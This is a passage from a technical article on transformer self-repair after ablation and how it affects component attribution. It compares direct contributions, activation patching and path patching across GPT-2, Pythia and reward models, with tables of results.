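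A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the strongest repairer alone made up for at least 10% of the removed head's contribution on more than 40% of the selected tokens. The neurons involved varied between tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens, so one could not label a fixed set of neurons as erasers and correct for them. Perhaps 40% of the neurons in the last layer also made small changes that largely cancelled each other.

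#### Why models repair themselves

Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. If an early head normally completes a task, later heads that could do the same task have nothing to add. If the early head is removed, the task is still incomplete when the stream reaches the later heads, so they can do it instead.

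Some heads respond to their own output in this way. When Rushing and Nanda added three times such a head's output back to the stream it reads, the head contributed less. But repair did not seem to occur for heads that perform basic operations, such as looking up the previous token, and some known mechanisms need a fixed sequence of specialised heads. The hypothesis may therefore explain only some components.

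### A full account of the repair in one task

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair exactly, without percentages of small numbers. They used the repeated-name task, in which retrieval heads copy the right name. Later copy-suppression heads notice a name that the model is about to predict and lower its logit, which is erasure by attention heads. Let $D$ be the direct contribution that the removed retrieval heads lose and $H$ the actual fall in the lead of the right name. Then

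$$D-H=R+B+N .$$

$R$ is the release of suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the changed normalisation scale. All direct contributions are calculated with the scale from the intact run.

In the largest GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of the ten strongest retrieval heads to zero, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from suppression heads, which had subtracted 0.41 logits before the ablation (about 9% of the right name's lead) and subtracted much less after it. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, and the normalisation supplied about 0.14. The 0.51 is a net figure for those heads and MLP layers together, so it doesn't show how much any MLP layer supplied.

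They then compared six Pythia models after removing a similar amount of direct contribution from each. They repeated the comparison with the most responsive backup heads held at the outputs they had before the removal, and again with the most responsive suppression heads held as well. The table gives the results in logits.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with both groups held |
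|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the right name's lead grew slightly after the removal, so the fall is negative. Someone with only the ablation would conclude that the retrieval heads were useless or even harmful. Holding the two groups of responding heads fixed restores most of the expected damage, and all of it at 1B. In the 2.8B model, the damage then reaches twice the removed contribution, because the fixed heads also affect later layers.

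The larger models restored less, partly because they had less suppression to release, about 5% of the lead at 12B compared with 25% at 410M. In the smaller models, a logit-lens reading of the lead rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it peaks at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot and then correct themselves, but did not test this by intervening in training.

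Repair also occurred when the heads stayed active. In the 410M model, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4 bits, with a deliberately poor choice of rounding levels. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the lead fell by only 0.54, so the repair is not just an artefact of setting outputs to zero. All these experiments damage attention heads in one narrow task, and the trend with size may not hold for MLP layers.

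### Large disagreements that repair may not explain

*reward-lens* (2026) directly compares projection with patching in reward models, which score how good a response is instead of predicting a token. It projects each layer's output onto the direction that produces the score. For one pair of responses compared on helpfulness, it ranked the 32 attention and 32 MLP layers of a Skywork model by both methods.

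| Rank | By direct contribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31 (5.60) | MLP 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP 30 (1.90) | MLP 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP 29 (0.91) | Attention 0 (6.09) |

The late MLP layers that lead the first ranking had almost no effect when patched. Self-repair by later layers cannot explain this for MLP 31, which is the last layer, though the changed normalisation scale might have compensated for it. A simpler possible explanation is that MLP 31 writes nearly the same vector for both responses. Patching would then barely change its output, while its direct contribution, measured from zero, would still be large. Subtracting its direct contribution on the other response would test this. Self-repair is also not needed to explain why the early layers lead in the patching column, since nearly everything in the network depends on them. The ranking covers a single pair of responses.

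Another apparent conflict comes partly from terminology. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that turns numerical data into formulas. They looked for circuits, small sets of attention heads and MLP layers that suffice for producing a symbol such as "sin". Their own search method found a working circuit of 57 components for the sine. They also tried a method they call direct logit attribution, which ranked the components and then restored them in that order to a model in which everything else had been replaced by averages. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the method needed almost all of the components to recover the model's performance.

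In their usage, however, the term means patching out one component at a time and recording the change in the logit, with later layers free to respond. This measures a total effect rather than projecting the component's write onto a target direction. The components are also in the encoder, which affects the prediction only through a separate decoder stack, so they have no direct route to the logits. The result is therefore evidence against building a circuit from single ablations, not against projecting writes. Redundancy is a plausible reason. If two components can replace each other, removing either one alone changes little, so both rank low even though the circuit needs one of them.

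### How much of a ranking survives

Self-repair makes an ablation understate a component's direct contribution, but Rushing and Nanda argue that this often matters little when the goal is only to identify which components belong to a circuit. A few components contribute far more than the rest. If two heads contribute 10 and 1, and later layers restore 70% of the first head's contribution when it is ablated, the measured effect is 3, which is still larger than the second head's 1. Repair is also generally incomplete, so ablating an important component usually still has some effect.

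This defence is weaker for a ranking of MLP layers. A model may have only 32 of them, and we often want to know which of two similar layers matters more. Suppose two layers contribute 2 and 1.5 to the target logit, and later layers restore 70% of the first contribution and 10% of the second. Ablating each layer then lowers the logit by 0.6 and 1.35 respectively, which reverses their order. Rushing and Nanda warn about borderline components and about narrow tasks where the repair is complete, as it was in the smaller Pythia models.

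*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) argues for trusting direct contributions over patching. It studies prompts whose examples contradict each other, where some attention heads detect the conflict and later ones resolve it. Patching a detecting head with its output from a prompt without the conflict leaves the later heads with no conflict to resolve, so the detecting head appears to have resolved it. The study counts this as a false positive and uses direct contributions instead, because they measure what each head wrote given its actual input.

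The detecting head influences the answer, so a study of influence should include it. It is a false positive only in a study of which head writes the resolution into the logits.

Path patching avoids having to choose between the two measures, because it changes one route at a time. One replaces an earlier component's output only in the input of a chosen later component and leaves every other copy of it intact. In the opening example, the first layer adds 2, the second adds −1.4, and the logit is 0.6. The possible cuts give:

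| Route cut | First layer's term | Second layer's term | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| First layer to logit | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| First layer to second layer | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking the path from the first layer to the second raises the logit by 1.4, which shows that the second layer erases what the first one writes. If a third layer had caused both writes, blocking this path would not change the logit.

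Gupta and colleagues made such cuts in Pythia-410M. When they removed the retrieval heads' output everywhere, the backup heads contributed more. When they removed it only from the inputs of selected later heads, the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. The backup heads must therefore respond to a change passed on by something between them and the retrieval heads, not simply to the missing signal in their own input.

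Rushing and Nanda suggest path patching for a different reason, to keep an intervention from taking the model too far from its normal range. They suggest freezing the normalisation scale during an ablation for the same reason. Freezing removes the repair caused by the residual stream's smaller norm but lets later layers respond to the ablation, so comparing results with and without freezing separates the two effects. With either technique, a later layer may still receive a combination of writes that no text would produce.

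Testing every route also takes a lot of work. A model with 32 MLP layers has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, not counting attention. It makes sense to start with the layers whose direct contribution and ablation effect differ most, and with later layers whose contributions have the opposite sign.
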